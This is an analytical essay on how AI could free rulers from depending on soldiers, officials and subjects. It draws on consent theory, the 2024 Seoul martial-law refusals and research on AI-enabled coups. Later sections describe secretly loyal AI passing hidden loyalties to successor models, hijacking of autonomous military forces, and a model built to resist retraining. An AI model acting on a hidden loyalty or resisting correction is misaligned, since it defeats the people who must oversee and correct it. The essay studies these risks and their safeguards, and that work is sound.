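# How AI changes the material bases of political power

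## What political power rests on, and what AI could replace

Political power is the ability to make decisions for a whole society and to get people to follow them. No ruler has ever exercised it alone. A king needed soldiers to fight, peasants to feed the soldiers, clerks to record who owed what, and priests or jurists to explain why he should be king. A modern president or party secretary needs the same kinds of help from far more people. Those people could refuse, do the work badly or support a rival, so rulers have had to give them something in return, such as pay, land, protection, schools and sometimes the vote.

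Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to this bargain because it can do some of the work that rulers need from people. If software can assess taxes and machines can patrol streets, a ruler may need fewer people and owe less to the rest. How far this could go depends on what rulers need, who supplies it now, and whether AI can supply it instead.

A *ruler* here is whoever holds the highest effective authority in a state, whether one person or a small group, elected or not. A *base of power* is something a ruler needs in order to rule. The five bases are coercion, production and revenue, information, administration, and legitimacy, which is the belief among subjects or officials that the ruler has a right to their obedience.

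### Power to act and power over people

The word "power" commonly means either making others do what one wants (power over) or being able to act (power to). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes a long disagreement between writers who define power in the first way and those who define it in the second. A government that drains a marsh has power to act, and if it conscripts villagers to dig the ditches, it also has power over them.

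The British-American sociologist Michael Mann (2012), in *Globalizations*, similarly distinguishes collective power, which people gain by cooperating towards shared goals, from distributive power, which some people have over others. Most real relations involve both. Workers and employers, for example, quarrel over wages but need each other to earn a living.

For most of history, carrying out any large project required power over people, because the project needed many workers. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Whoever runs such an undertaking has to persuade the staff that its purpose is good, or at least tolerable. An AI workforce would remove that need. But more power to act does not automatically bring more power over people, which shifts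 when some people come to need others more or less than before. A state whose AI designs a better vaccine, for example, has not gained control over anyone.

### Four sources, five bases

Mann's broader account of power helps show who depends on whom. *The Sources of Social Power*, his four-volume history, argues that societies form around ideological, economic, military and political power. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. Military power is the organisation of concentrated, lethal violence, and political power is the central regulation of life within a territory. The four are partly independent, but in practice institutions such as capitalism or the nation-state combine them.

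Social theorists usually identify three sources of power and treat military power as part of political power. Schroeder's *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Mann calls the separation of the two contentious. The separation is useful here because armies have at times escaped the control of civilian governments, so a ruler who automates every ministry may still lose control of the army.

| Base of power | Mann's source | Who has supplied it | Work that AI might take over |
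|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Military; political for police and courts | Soldiers, police, prison guards | Patrol, targeting, guarding |
| Production and revenue | Economic | Workers, farmers, firms, taxpayers | Most paid work, in the extreme case |
| Information | Political | Census-takers, informers, local officials | Watching, reading, record-keeping |
| Administration | Political | Civil servants, judges, tax officers | Assessing, deciding, drafting |
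| Legitimacy | Ideological | Clergy, teachers, journalists, believing subjects | Persuasion, though perhaps not belief |

Political power has two rows because AI may be able to gather and interpret information about a population well before it can govern one. Mann uses the term "infrastructural power" for a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there, which draws on both abilities.

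AI affects the four sources of power unevenly, and its economic effect is the clearest. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI developers aim to automate nearly all tasks. If they succeed, income will move from wages to the owners of capital, a much smaller group, whether the profits go to AI developers, chip makers or the firms that use AI. Fleets of drones would shift military leverage from soldiers to whoever commands the fleet. The effect on ideological power is harder to predict, because AI can produce sermons and propaganda in any quantity, but audiences may still prefer a human preacher. The other three sources tend to translate into political power, since money can buy influence over officials and force can topple a government. Automation alone would weaken workers and soldiers even with many competing AI developers, though the shift would be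 larger if one developer had a runaway lead.

The sociologist G. William Domhoff, on his website Who Rules America, compares power to energy in physics because it changes form and no form is more basic than the others. A ruler can therefore use strength in one base of power to make up for weakness in another. The ruler's opponents can do the same, as dockers do when they strike to bring down a government.

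### Emerson's rule, and a tax office

The American sociologist Richard Emerson worked out a rule for when needing someone less changes who controls whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treats power as a feature of a relation between two parties, so that "X has power" means little until one adds over whom. A's *dependence* on B rises with how much A wants what B can provide. It falls with how easily A can get the same thing elsewhere. B's power over A equals that dependence:

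P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Emerson defines B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, whether or not B ever tries. A separate equation covers A's power over B, and the difference between the two is one side's power advantage. Emerson also counts the cost of alternatives, so an expensive substitute lowers dependence less than a cheap one. He gives only the direction of these effects and leaves their size to observation.

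Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, even though B has not changed, and Emerson expects A to slowly start dominating their games.

AI can affect a ruler's power through *substitution* or *amplification*. Substitution means that AI does what people did for the ruler, so the ruler needs those people less. Amplification means that AI makes the people who serve or resist a ruler more effective without replacing them. The two can have opposite effects, as the example of a hypothetical tax office shows.

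Suppose the office brings in 100 units of revenue a year. If the officers walked out, the ruler could hire untrained replacements who would collect 30 in the first year. One rough measure of the ruler's dependence on the officers is the loss they could inflict, which is 70 units.

AI tools might raise the officers' collections from 100 to 150. If raw recruits with the same tools could collect only 60, a walkout would cost the ruler 90, and amplification would have made the officers more powerful. If the tools help beginners most and recruits could collect 120, a walkout would cost only 30, so the officers would have lost more than half their leverage despite collecting more. If the ruler could instead buy software that collects 95 after its costs, with no officers at all, a walkout by officers collecting the original 100 would cost only 5. The ruler would benefit without dismissing anyone,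 because under Emerson's rule the alternative only has to be available.

Emerson also lists four ways an unequal relation can move back towards balance. The weaker side can want less, find other suppliers, make itself more valued (by conferring status on the stronger side, for example), or join with others to cut off the stronger side's alternatives. A union of tax officers relies on the last of these. It can enrol or shame people recruited to replace its members, but it can't do either to software.

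Much of the officers' lost leverage passes to the software company. If the ruler dismisses the officers and the company then withdraws its product, the ruler is left with raw recruits and 30 units. That is a loss of 65, almost as much as the officers could inflict at the start. The ruler now depends on one supplier instead of thousands of officials, and whether the ruler is freer depends on how firmly the ruler controls that supplier. The ruler also still needs taxpayers to earn the income that the software taxes, and AI can increase their leverage too, for instance by helping them hide that income.

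### The dispensability claim

The *dispensability claim* is that advanced AI lets rulers maintain every base of their power, including tax collection, without the cooperation of large numbers of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this argument about dictators, who have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. If AI that follows a dictator's commands could perform the state's key functions, the dictator would no longer need that coalition.

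The claim that AI could make people dispensable to a ruler can refer to the ruling coalition or to ordinary people. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, lists "unitary leadership" and "human redundancy" as separate ways in which concentrated power could become permanent. Under unitary leadership, generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials can no longer threaten a coup, because loyal AI systems carry out the leader's will directly. Under human redundancy, ordinary people lose the leverage they have had through their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with government. Either could happen without the other. A ruler might automate farms and factories but remain vulnerable to a military coup. Strictly, the dispensability claim is about ordinary people, and it concerns keeping power, whereas Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar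 have studied how a small group might use AI to seize it.

The claim assumes, first, that AI can perform every task essential to a ruler. If AI handles nine-tenths of tax collection but the system fails without the people who do the rest, those people keep great leverage. AI must be this capable across all five bases, because a group that is indispensable in one can bargain over the others.

The AI must also obey its controller. A system that refuses unlawful orders, secretly serves its developer, or pursues its own aims is a new party to bargain with.

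Finally, control of the AI must rest with few people. If running it takes the willing cooperation of thousands of engineers, chip makers and power-station staff, the ruler still depends on many people. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies are few, but they are not rulers, and for most governments they are also foreign. 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, acknowledges that the number of leading AI firms might grow, and that competition might keep strong models available to ordinary customers.

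Each of the three assumptions is open to doubt, and the full claim depends on all of them. Weaker versions depend on less, since a ruler would benefit even from being able to do without half the officials.

### States that stop relying on people

The dispensability claim is about a ruler who stays in charge, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also run on human work and thought, so they cannot stray too far from what humans need. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human work and thought.

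They apply this to three things that citizens contribute to the state, the first of which is taxes. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and encourage enterprise, but that reason is much weaker if its revenue comes from the profits of AI. They compare this to the rentier state, which draws its income from a source such as oil and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army while asking little of everyone else.

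Governments also depend on soldiers and police, who can overthrow them, stand aside while others do it, or individually refuse orders. Automating security work weakens these checks, and AI surveillance could let the state stop unrest before it starts. People also write, interpret and apply the law with some discretion. If AI does more of this, the law could become too complex for citizens to deal with unaided.

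Governments would have reasons to replace people with AI even if their leaders meant well. A state that keeps humans in its defence and planning may fall behind one that does not. AI administrators would be cheaper and faster than human ones. If the state can control them, they also would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a severe one. In relative disempowerment, crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but votes count for less because AI systems draft the laws and carry them out. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep even basic freedoms. Politicians may lose control too, because they come to rely on AI for advice about what to enact and what the law already is. This differs from the dispensability claim, in which the AI does what the ruler wants.

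This account of incentives is persuasive, but the evidence for it is mostly historical analogy, and the history is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states that depended heavily on their people have also committed genocide. They argue that dependence still set an outer limit, because regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Governments also have reasons other than usefulness to treat people decently. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments still court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens' power becomes easier to roll back once the state no longer needs what citizens contribute. It is hard to judge from existing cases whether law and habit could protect the vote without that need. Oil monarchies are poor guides because most of them never had broad voting rights to lose.

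How soon any of this could happen depends partly on what AI can do, and as of December 2026 it is far more capable at cognitive work than at physical work. AI agents, meaning AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is substitution if the agent needs no help, and amplification if a person still has to steer or correct it. Arresting a suspect or repairing a power line also takes a body, and while software can be copied quickly, someone has to build, power and maintain each robot. A ruler who tried to replace people today would therefore get much further with clerks, analysts and censors than with prison guards and road crews.

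## Why rulers need obedience, and whether machines can supply it

The consent theory of power, which took shape over four centuries, holds that even a tyrant has only the power other people lend him. Anyone who thinks AI could free rulers from depending on their subjects has to answer it. Its main proponents disagreed about whose help a ruler needs, and one of them, Hannah Arendt, named robot soldiers as the exception more than fifty years ago.

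### From borrowed eyes to robot soldiers

The French lawyer Étienne de La Boétie was still in his teens when, around 1548, he wrote the essay that Harry Kurz translated as *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (1942). He asked why a million people put up with one man who has two eyes and two hands like anybody else. He argued that a tyrant can spy on his subjects only with eyes they provide, and beat them only with arms he borrows from them. They don't need to attack him, because he will fall if they stop supporting him.

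Freedom is harder to take than this suggests, and La Boétie partly explained why. People born into subjection are used to it, and many others profit from it. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, he wrote, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more govern provinces and handle money under the six hundred. Millions more are tied to the tyrant through these officials. He put little faith in guards, since more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. AI could reduce the number of people a tyrant depends on. If software replaced the six thousand officials, the tyrant would have fewer accomplices to pay and fear.

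Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant the belief that a government is useful, that it has a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. Fear is secondary, because one man's own strength can frighten very few people unless others already obey him. Hume granted that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but said such a ruler still had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The guards are a much smaller group than La Boétie's millions, and robot guards would have no opinions to win over.

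The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, used "power" to mean what people can do by acting together, and distinguished it from violence, which relies on implements. Power always needs numbers, while violence can do without them up to a point, and its extreme form is one against all. Violence can destroy power, and Arendt thought that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre against an enemy such as Stalin. But violence cannot create power, so a government that turns to it while losing support ends up weaker. Even a tyrant needs helpers, such as secret police and informers.

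Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could end the superiority of power over violence. In a passage that opens the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She did not think this was far off. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969) she repeated a prediction, which proved far too early, that robots would replace human soldiers "within a very few years".

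Roger Berkowitz, who wrote the Hannah Arendt Center's commentary, points out that people still have to build, program and maintain the machines. He doubts this is much of a safeguard, because an electrician can justify his job more easily than a secret policeman can justify arresting and killing dissenters. That seems right about individual conscience, though a few essential technicians might have more leverage than a crowd of replaceable policemen. Arendt's exception is also narrower than the dispensability claim, because a man with a push button could kill people but still need clerks to collect taxes, unless AI replaced them too.

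### Sharp's argument, step by step

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a theory that protesters could use. His *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) ran to 902 pages, and Sharp's *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (2013) is a short version of it, based mainly on a condensation that Jaime González Bernal made in Spanish. The argument goes as follows:

1. Rulers have no power of their own, so their power must come from outside them.
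2. It comes from six sources in society: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habit and shared faith, material resources, and sanctions, meaning punishments.
3. **Every one of these sources depends on the obedience and cooperation of people.**
4. People choose whether to obey, even when a ruler threatens them.
5. They can therefore stop, and the ruler loses power according to how many stop and how much the ruler depends on them.
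6. If enough people hold out for long enough despite punishment, the ruler becomes an ordinary person.

Step 3 is the one that AI could make false. Step 4 is less doubtful than it may look, because Sharp used "consent" very broadly, to include obedience out of fear. By his definition, someone who walks to jail has obeyed, unlike someone the guards drag there. Physical force can move people, hold them still or take their property, but it cannot make them work. Soldiers who shoot men for refusing to dig a ditch still need someone else to dig it.

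With a digging machine, the ruler gets the ditch whether or not the villagers agree. The ruler now needs them only to keep out of the way, and guards can force them to do that. So automation reduces the number of people a ruler needs, and it also changes what the ruler needs from everyone else, from active work to passivity, which is far easier to compel.

Activists who teach Sharp's theory often draw a regime as a roof resting on columns. The columns, called *pillars of support*, are organisations whose cooperation keeps a ruler in place, such as the army, the civil service and businesses. Activists look for the weakest pillar and, within it, the people with the loosest ties to the regime, who are more likely to be conscripts than generals. When Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin in 1920, workers went on strike, bankers refused cheques that lacked an official's signature, and typists would not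 type his proclamations. The coup collapsed within four days. Today Kapp could produce his proclamations without typists, but he would still need the banks to cooperate.

### Which of the six sources AI could supply

AI can most readily supply skills and knowledge, since it already does much of the work of programmers and analysts. It is harder for AI to supply what Sharp called human resources, meaning the number of people who obey or help a ruler and their share of the population. AI cannot increase the number of willing subjects, but it can do the work a ruler wanted them to do. Sharp also thought that more detailed control would require more helpers. That was true of informers and censors, but software that reads everyone's messages needs far fewer people per message.

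Once robots are good enough, AI could run the mines, power grids and factories that supply a ruler's material resources, but it cannot create land or ore, or make other people trade. Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent action includes refusing a government's money, which a foreign chip maker could do as easily as a shopkeeper.

Sanctions depend on some people to carry out the punishment and on others to fear it. AI could replace the people who punish, but not the people who must be afraid. Sharp added that punishment works best where most people already obey, since the police can then find the few who do not. Mass disobedience can overwhelm the police, but automated surveillance and policing would raise the number of people needed to do so, perhaps beyond what any movement could organise.

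That leaves authority and the intangible factors, which AI cannot supply because they consist of people's beliefs and habits. AI may help a ruler shape those beliefs, but people still have to hold them.

Rulers may not always need their subjects' belief. Sharp called authority necessary to any regime, mainly because helpers who reject a ruler's authority do their work badly or stop doing it. If software does the work, losing authority harms a ruler much less. AI might therefore reduce the importance of the two sources of power that it cannot supply.

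### What Sharp left out

Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist, argued in a 1989 review essay that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects was too simple. In a bureaucracy, for example, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Martin also described factory workers who want to leave and set up production for themselves. They are free to do so in principle, but if they moved onto someone else's property the police would evict them, and their old employer could easily replace them. Workers are also divided by skill, pay, sex and ethnicity, and many benefit considerably from the system that exploits them. Telling them to withdraw consent does not explain how they could overcome these obstacles.

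Martin thought this weakness also showed in what happens after a ruler falls. Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1978–79 largely by nonviolent means, but the revolution soon produced another repressive government, partly because the Shah's bureaucracy and army were still there to use. Automated ministries might pass to a new ruler even more smoothly, since nobody would have to win over their staff.

Sharp did consider structure. In a 1986 lecture, published as *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he said that people without organisations of their own are usually helpless, because a ruler can deal with them one by one. They need what he called loci of power, such as churches, unions, towns and professional groups. He added that the leverage of these bodies depends partly on how much the ruler needs what they supply, which is close to Emerson's rule about dependence. Martin himself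 thought Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than structural theories. Experienced organisers usually know how power works in their own town, and a simple theory at least suggests actions they can take.

Martin also defended Sharp against the Dutch critic Koen Koch, who argued in 1984 that modern states concentrate so many sources of power in their own institutions that the public's refusal to obey would make little difference. Martin replied that these institutions include soldiers, police and officials, whose consent a ruler also needs. This reply is a good one for any state run by people, but it weakens each time software takes over an official's job, and Koch would be right about a fully automated state.

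### Models that refuse

Refusal might survive automation if the machines themselves could refuse. In January 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its model Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the text in training, but concedes in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), that Claude's outputs might not always match it. In a passage that the legal scholar Gilad Abiri quotes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, and wants it to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic is the one asking.

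Abiri credits the company for this but objects that it alone decides what the rule means. In a 2023 experiment, about a thousand Americans helped write principles for an AI model, and their version overlapped with Anthropic's by only about half. Abiri complains that the new constitution makes no use of that experiment. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Lisa Klaassen and Ralph Schroeder (2026) make a related point about the word "constitution". In a state, different people write, enforce and interpret the law, whereas Anthropic does all three and can change the text when it likes.

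The rule also has a gap for government and military models, where a ruler would most want one. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and a spokesperson said that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Klaassen and Schroeder report that in court filings the company described its government model as "less prone to refuse" requests that the company prohibits for civilians.

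In early 2026, the Department of Defense demanded the use of Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's managers refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for foreign adversaries. Abiri notes that the company relied on its contract because Claude's constitution did not apply. Even after a government-wide ban, American forces kept using Claude to identify targets in Iran because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

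Even a developer that wanted its military models to refuse orders would have to decide when they should. Tom Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (2026) describes scenarios in which the things people want from AI conflict. In one, a General Rennick commands an armoured corps of drones and robots through a single AI system. He tells it that foreign agents have compromised the government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, jam Congress's communications and disperse protesters. Most people would want the AI to refuse. In a second version, he also produces an authentic memo declaring the deployment lawful, from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The AI finds the memo's reasoning unsound, but does not know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. If it obeys, it may assist a coup, but if it refuses, it puts its own reading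 of the law above that of the proper authority.

In Davidson's most awkward case, thousands of officers each control part of an automated army, so directing the whole of it takes many people's cooperation. An AI system then receives a fully lawful order, with no plot behind it, to put the army under a single terminal. Whoever held the terminal, even a thief, would have complete control. Carrying out the order would end the dependence in Sharp's step 3 by ordinary administrative means, and a rule against *illegitimate* concentration of power would not clearly forbid it.

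Whether a trained refusal counts as withholding consent in Sharp's sense depends on who is giving the order. Sharp did not require good motives, and he counted obedience out of habit or indifference as consent. Training does not disqualify a model's refusals either, since armies train their recruits too. General Rennick cannot retrain his AI in the middle of a coup, so its refusal obstructs him as much as a soldier's would. It may obstruct him more, because copies of one model will tend to refuse together, while in a human army he could look for a more willing unit. But if he found a lie that got one copy to obey, it would tend to work on the others too.

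The model's owner is in a much stronger position than a ruler who relies on people. In Sharp's account, subjects have leverage because a ruler has to persuade, pay or frighten them, and may fail. Arendt tells of a National Guardsman at Berkeley in 1969 who threw down his arms in front of protesting students and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more. The authorities rushed him to a psychiatrist, but that did not make the next guardsman reliable. An owner who dislikes a model's refusals can train a version without them and install it everywhere, without needing the model's consent. Sharp also counted on repression turning people against a regime, an effect he called "political jiu-jitsu", but retraining a model would leave no prisoner for the public to pity.

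Retraining still takes engineers, who could refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper, so a ruler would still need some human consent, but from a small technical staff instead of an army. A developer could also build a model that resists retraining, and its refusals would be much closer to a person withholding consent. But Davidson counts submission to retraining among the things people want from AI, with reason, since developers may need to correct a model whose values have come out wrong. If no owner could overrule a model, lawful governments would be as unable to control it as tyrants.

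## Soldiers, police and autonomous force

A head of state who wants to shut a parliament by force needs other people to do it. The order goes to a minister, then to generals, and down through colonels and captains to the soldiers at the parliament's doors. Torges's *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes how each rank turns a broad order into narrower ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes an instruction to steer one ship to certain coordinates. An army can act together only if each rank does this faithfully. But people at every rank can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out an order slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal.

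Soldiers can also withhold information from their commanders. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming missiles on a system he knew was new and untested. He decided the alarm was false and did not report it to his superiors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. Parliament could demand an end to it if enough members got into the building to vote. According to the Constitutional Court's later verdict, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon phoned the head of the police six times and told the army's special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside".

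The first refusal came from a senior commander, Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces. He sent his troops to parliament, but said three days later that he had defied the order to drag members out, which he had judged clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024).

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names others lower in the chain of command. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the troops' helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused it three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who also had orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his men not to cross the bridge to the island where parliament stands. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the army's 1st Corps, advised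 that an order to set up a joint control room with the police was illegal. Her corps sent no troops, though others did.

Low-ranking soldiers ordered to seize the election commission's servers stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop, The Korea Times (2024) reported. They left without the servers, although the Constitutional Court found that troops at the commission had taken staff members' phones. By about 1 a.m. parliament had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Council on Foreign Relations describes at least one young soldier bowing in apology as the special forces left.

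The court concluded that parliament could vote so quickly only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police". Still, many people in the chain of command did much of what they were told. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to the constitutional law blog ICONnect. The court removed the police chief a year later for trying to keep lawmakers out, although he had not helped to arrest anyone, as Newsday (2025) reported. Some accounts of refusal also come from officers with reason to present themselves well. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison and four other commanders to between 10 and 18, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The account of the helicopter delay is easier to trust because Won gives times for it. The delay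 also suggests why small refusals mattered so much. Yoon had to stop parliament before it voted, so he could lose even if no unit turned against him.

Covert operations generally give fewer people the chance to object, and an earlier, more secret order from Yoon met less resistance. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), the case concerned drones that Yoon sent over Pyongyang in about October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

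Refusing is also risky for the officer, who may be wrong about the law. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that would follow if a senior American commander defied an apparently lawful presidential order to use force against the public at home.

### Guards who can remove the ruler

Yoon's soldiers merely failed to help him, but a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this problem the *guardianship dilemma*. One of them, Milan Svolik, has worked out how it affects rulers who use soldiers against their own people.

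Most dictators leave everyday repression to the police and security agencies. Svolik (2012) explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that these forces do not have enough people, equipment or training to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands. The ruler then has to call on the army. But the weapons and privileges that let soldiers crush the opposition also let them act against the ruler, and they know how badly the ruler needs them. In the formal model in his *Contracting on Violence* (2013), the army demands more independence and a say in policy, and threatens to step in if the government breaks the resulting deal.

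The outcome depends on how much the ruler needs the army. Tunisia's presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept their army small, badly equipped and out of politics, and accepted that this would leave them weaker against a revolt. This worked for decades. When protests overwhelmed Ben Ali's police in the winter of 2010–11, he ordered the army to help. Its chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused, and Ben Ali fled.

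Where the threat from below is very large, soldiers can get almost anything they ask for. When Cuba's president vetoed a bill in 1936 that gave the army a bigger role in rural schools, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress remove him. Where the threat is intermediate, the government and the army each test how far the other will go. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced out one army chief in 1998, but the army deposed him a year later when he tried to dismiss the next, Pervez Musharraf.

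Svolik attributes Ammar's refusal to the army's weak position, because soldiers kept out of repression lack the means, legal protection and political stake to play an active part in an uprising. Strong armies may also stand aside. Paine (2022) treats staging a coup and failing to defend the ruler as two kinds of disloyalty, and argues that dictators fear a competent army mainly because it can often survive a change of regime intact and so has little reason to save them. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think the dilemma is overstated, because soldiers who overthrow a government must still defeat whatever was threatening the state. A stronger foreign enemy can therefore make them more loyal.

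Rulers try to solve the problem by choosing their guards carefully. Muammar Gaddafi gave the most sensitive posts in Libya to his family and tribe, and Syria's Assads favoured members of their own Alawi sect, who had reason to fear that they would fall with the regime. Relying on secret police instead of soldiers does not fully solve the problem either. Dragu and Przeworski find in *Preventive Repression* that agencies which stop opponents from organising can also use their position to extract more from the ruler.

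### What changes if machines hold the weapons

In Svolik's account, soldiers have leverage because rulers need them when there are too few police. Machines could make up that shortfall. If Ben Ali had been able to put enough obedient robots on the streets of Tunis, General Ammar's refusal to help him would have mattered far less. Soldiers would lose bargaining power even if none of them lost their jobs, because under Emerson's rule, simply having an alternative makes the ruler less dependent on them. Generals and conscripts would both lose this power, including whatever part of it helped conscripts win the vote.

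Unless someone has trained them to refuse, the machines would also lack the motives behind both kinds of disloyalty, such as the desire for a bigger budget or a place in the next government. A ruler could have guards as dependable as Gaddafi's relatives were supposed to be, without being limited by the size of the ruling family.

The guardianship dilemma would then apply to whoever can direct the machines. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three ways this could go wrong. The most straightforward is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking for robots that obey him sounds reasonable, especially in a crisis. Developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and nobody would know which the robots would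 obey until the two conflicted.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The head of an AI company might replace the engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until the company sold a version to the army. Davidson and his co-authors judged in 2025 that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because it required a lot of technical work by people who might notice. Automating AI research would weaken that protection.

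The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning. They could hack an army's robots, or build their own force in secret. Building their own force is possible even if the army has automated nothing, since a company with enough robot factories could use them to make weapons.

These are scenarios that assume AI much more capable than anything available when the three wrote. Their best historical point is that a plotter doesn't need to control a whole army. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest from intervening. But it is unclear how well this carries over to robots. Human units often hold back because they don't want to fire on fellow soldiers or are waiting to see which side others join. Soldiers might have fewer qualms about firing on machines.

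### Twenty commanders or one model

Torges describes how an army could reach this point gradually. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft, replacing wingmen who could have questioned the pilot's orders. A "mothership" drone could then direct a swarm, moving the human up another level of command. If this continued, one person would command a fully autonomous force. Torges calls this position a single point of failure because whoever controlled it would control everything below it. A hacker could take it over, its rightful occupant could stage a coup, or the AI systems below could act against everyone.

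Some arithmetic shows how much a shared model could matter. Suppose a ruler needs 20 units to act, and each unit's commander obeys with probability 0.9. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

Now suppose that all 20 units run the same model, which accepts the order with probability 0.9. If it gives the same answer in every unit, all 20 obey 90% of the time and none obey the other 10%. On average 18 units obey, the same as with human units, but the human refusals are spread out.

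The example assumes that the ruler needs every unit. If any 15 would do, enough independent commanders would obey about 99% of the time, and a shared model would be less reliable. A shared model helps a ruler most when one refusal can stop the plan, as Colonel Kim's nearly did in Seoul when he grounded the helicopters.

Real commanders are not independent either. They talk to each other, and a rumour that the coup has already succeeded can persuade them all to support it. Copies of a model may also act differently, since each gets different information from its surroundings. Sounding out 20 colonels would probably get a ruler arrested, but with a private copy of the model he could try different wordings until one worked, so the 0.9 figure could change.

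Commanders can lose some of their independence even if they keep their jobs. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which officers who rely on the same models lose the differences of view that would help someone notice what the models miss. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, plotters hack the system that most officers consult, and it tells them all that the coup already has broad support.

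Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force in very few hands:

- **Integrity of command** makes sure that the force acts only on genuine orders, for instance by using cryptography to check who sent them.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one part of the network can reach, and avoids weaknesses that every unit shares.
- **Soundness of command** checks the order itself. Two or more people might have to approve it, or units lower down might refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

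Containment would help in the example above. If the 20 units ran five independent models, four units to each, the chance that all obeyed would fall from 90% to about 59%. In its earlier paper, Forethought similarly recommends having several suppliers of military AI and putting no single person in charge of enough of it to stage a coup.

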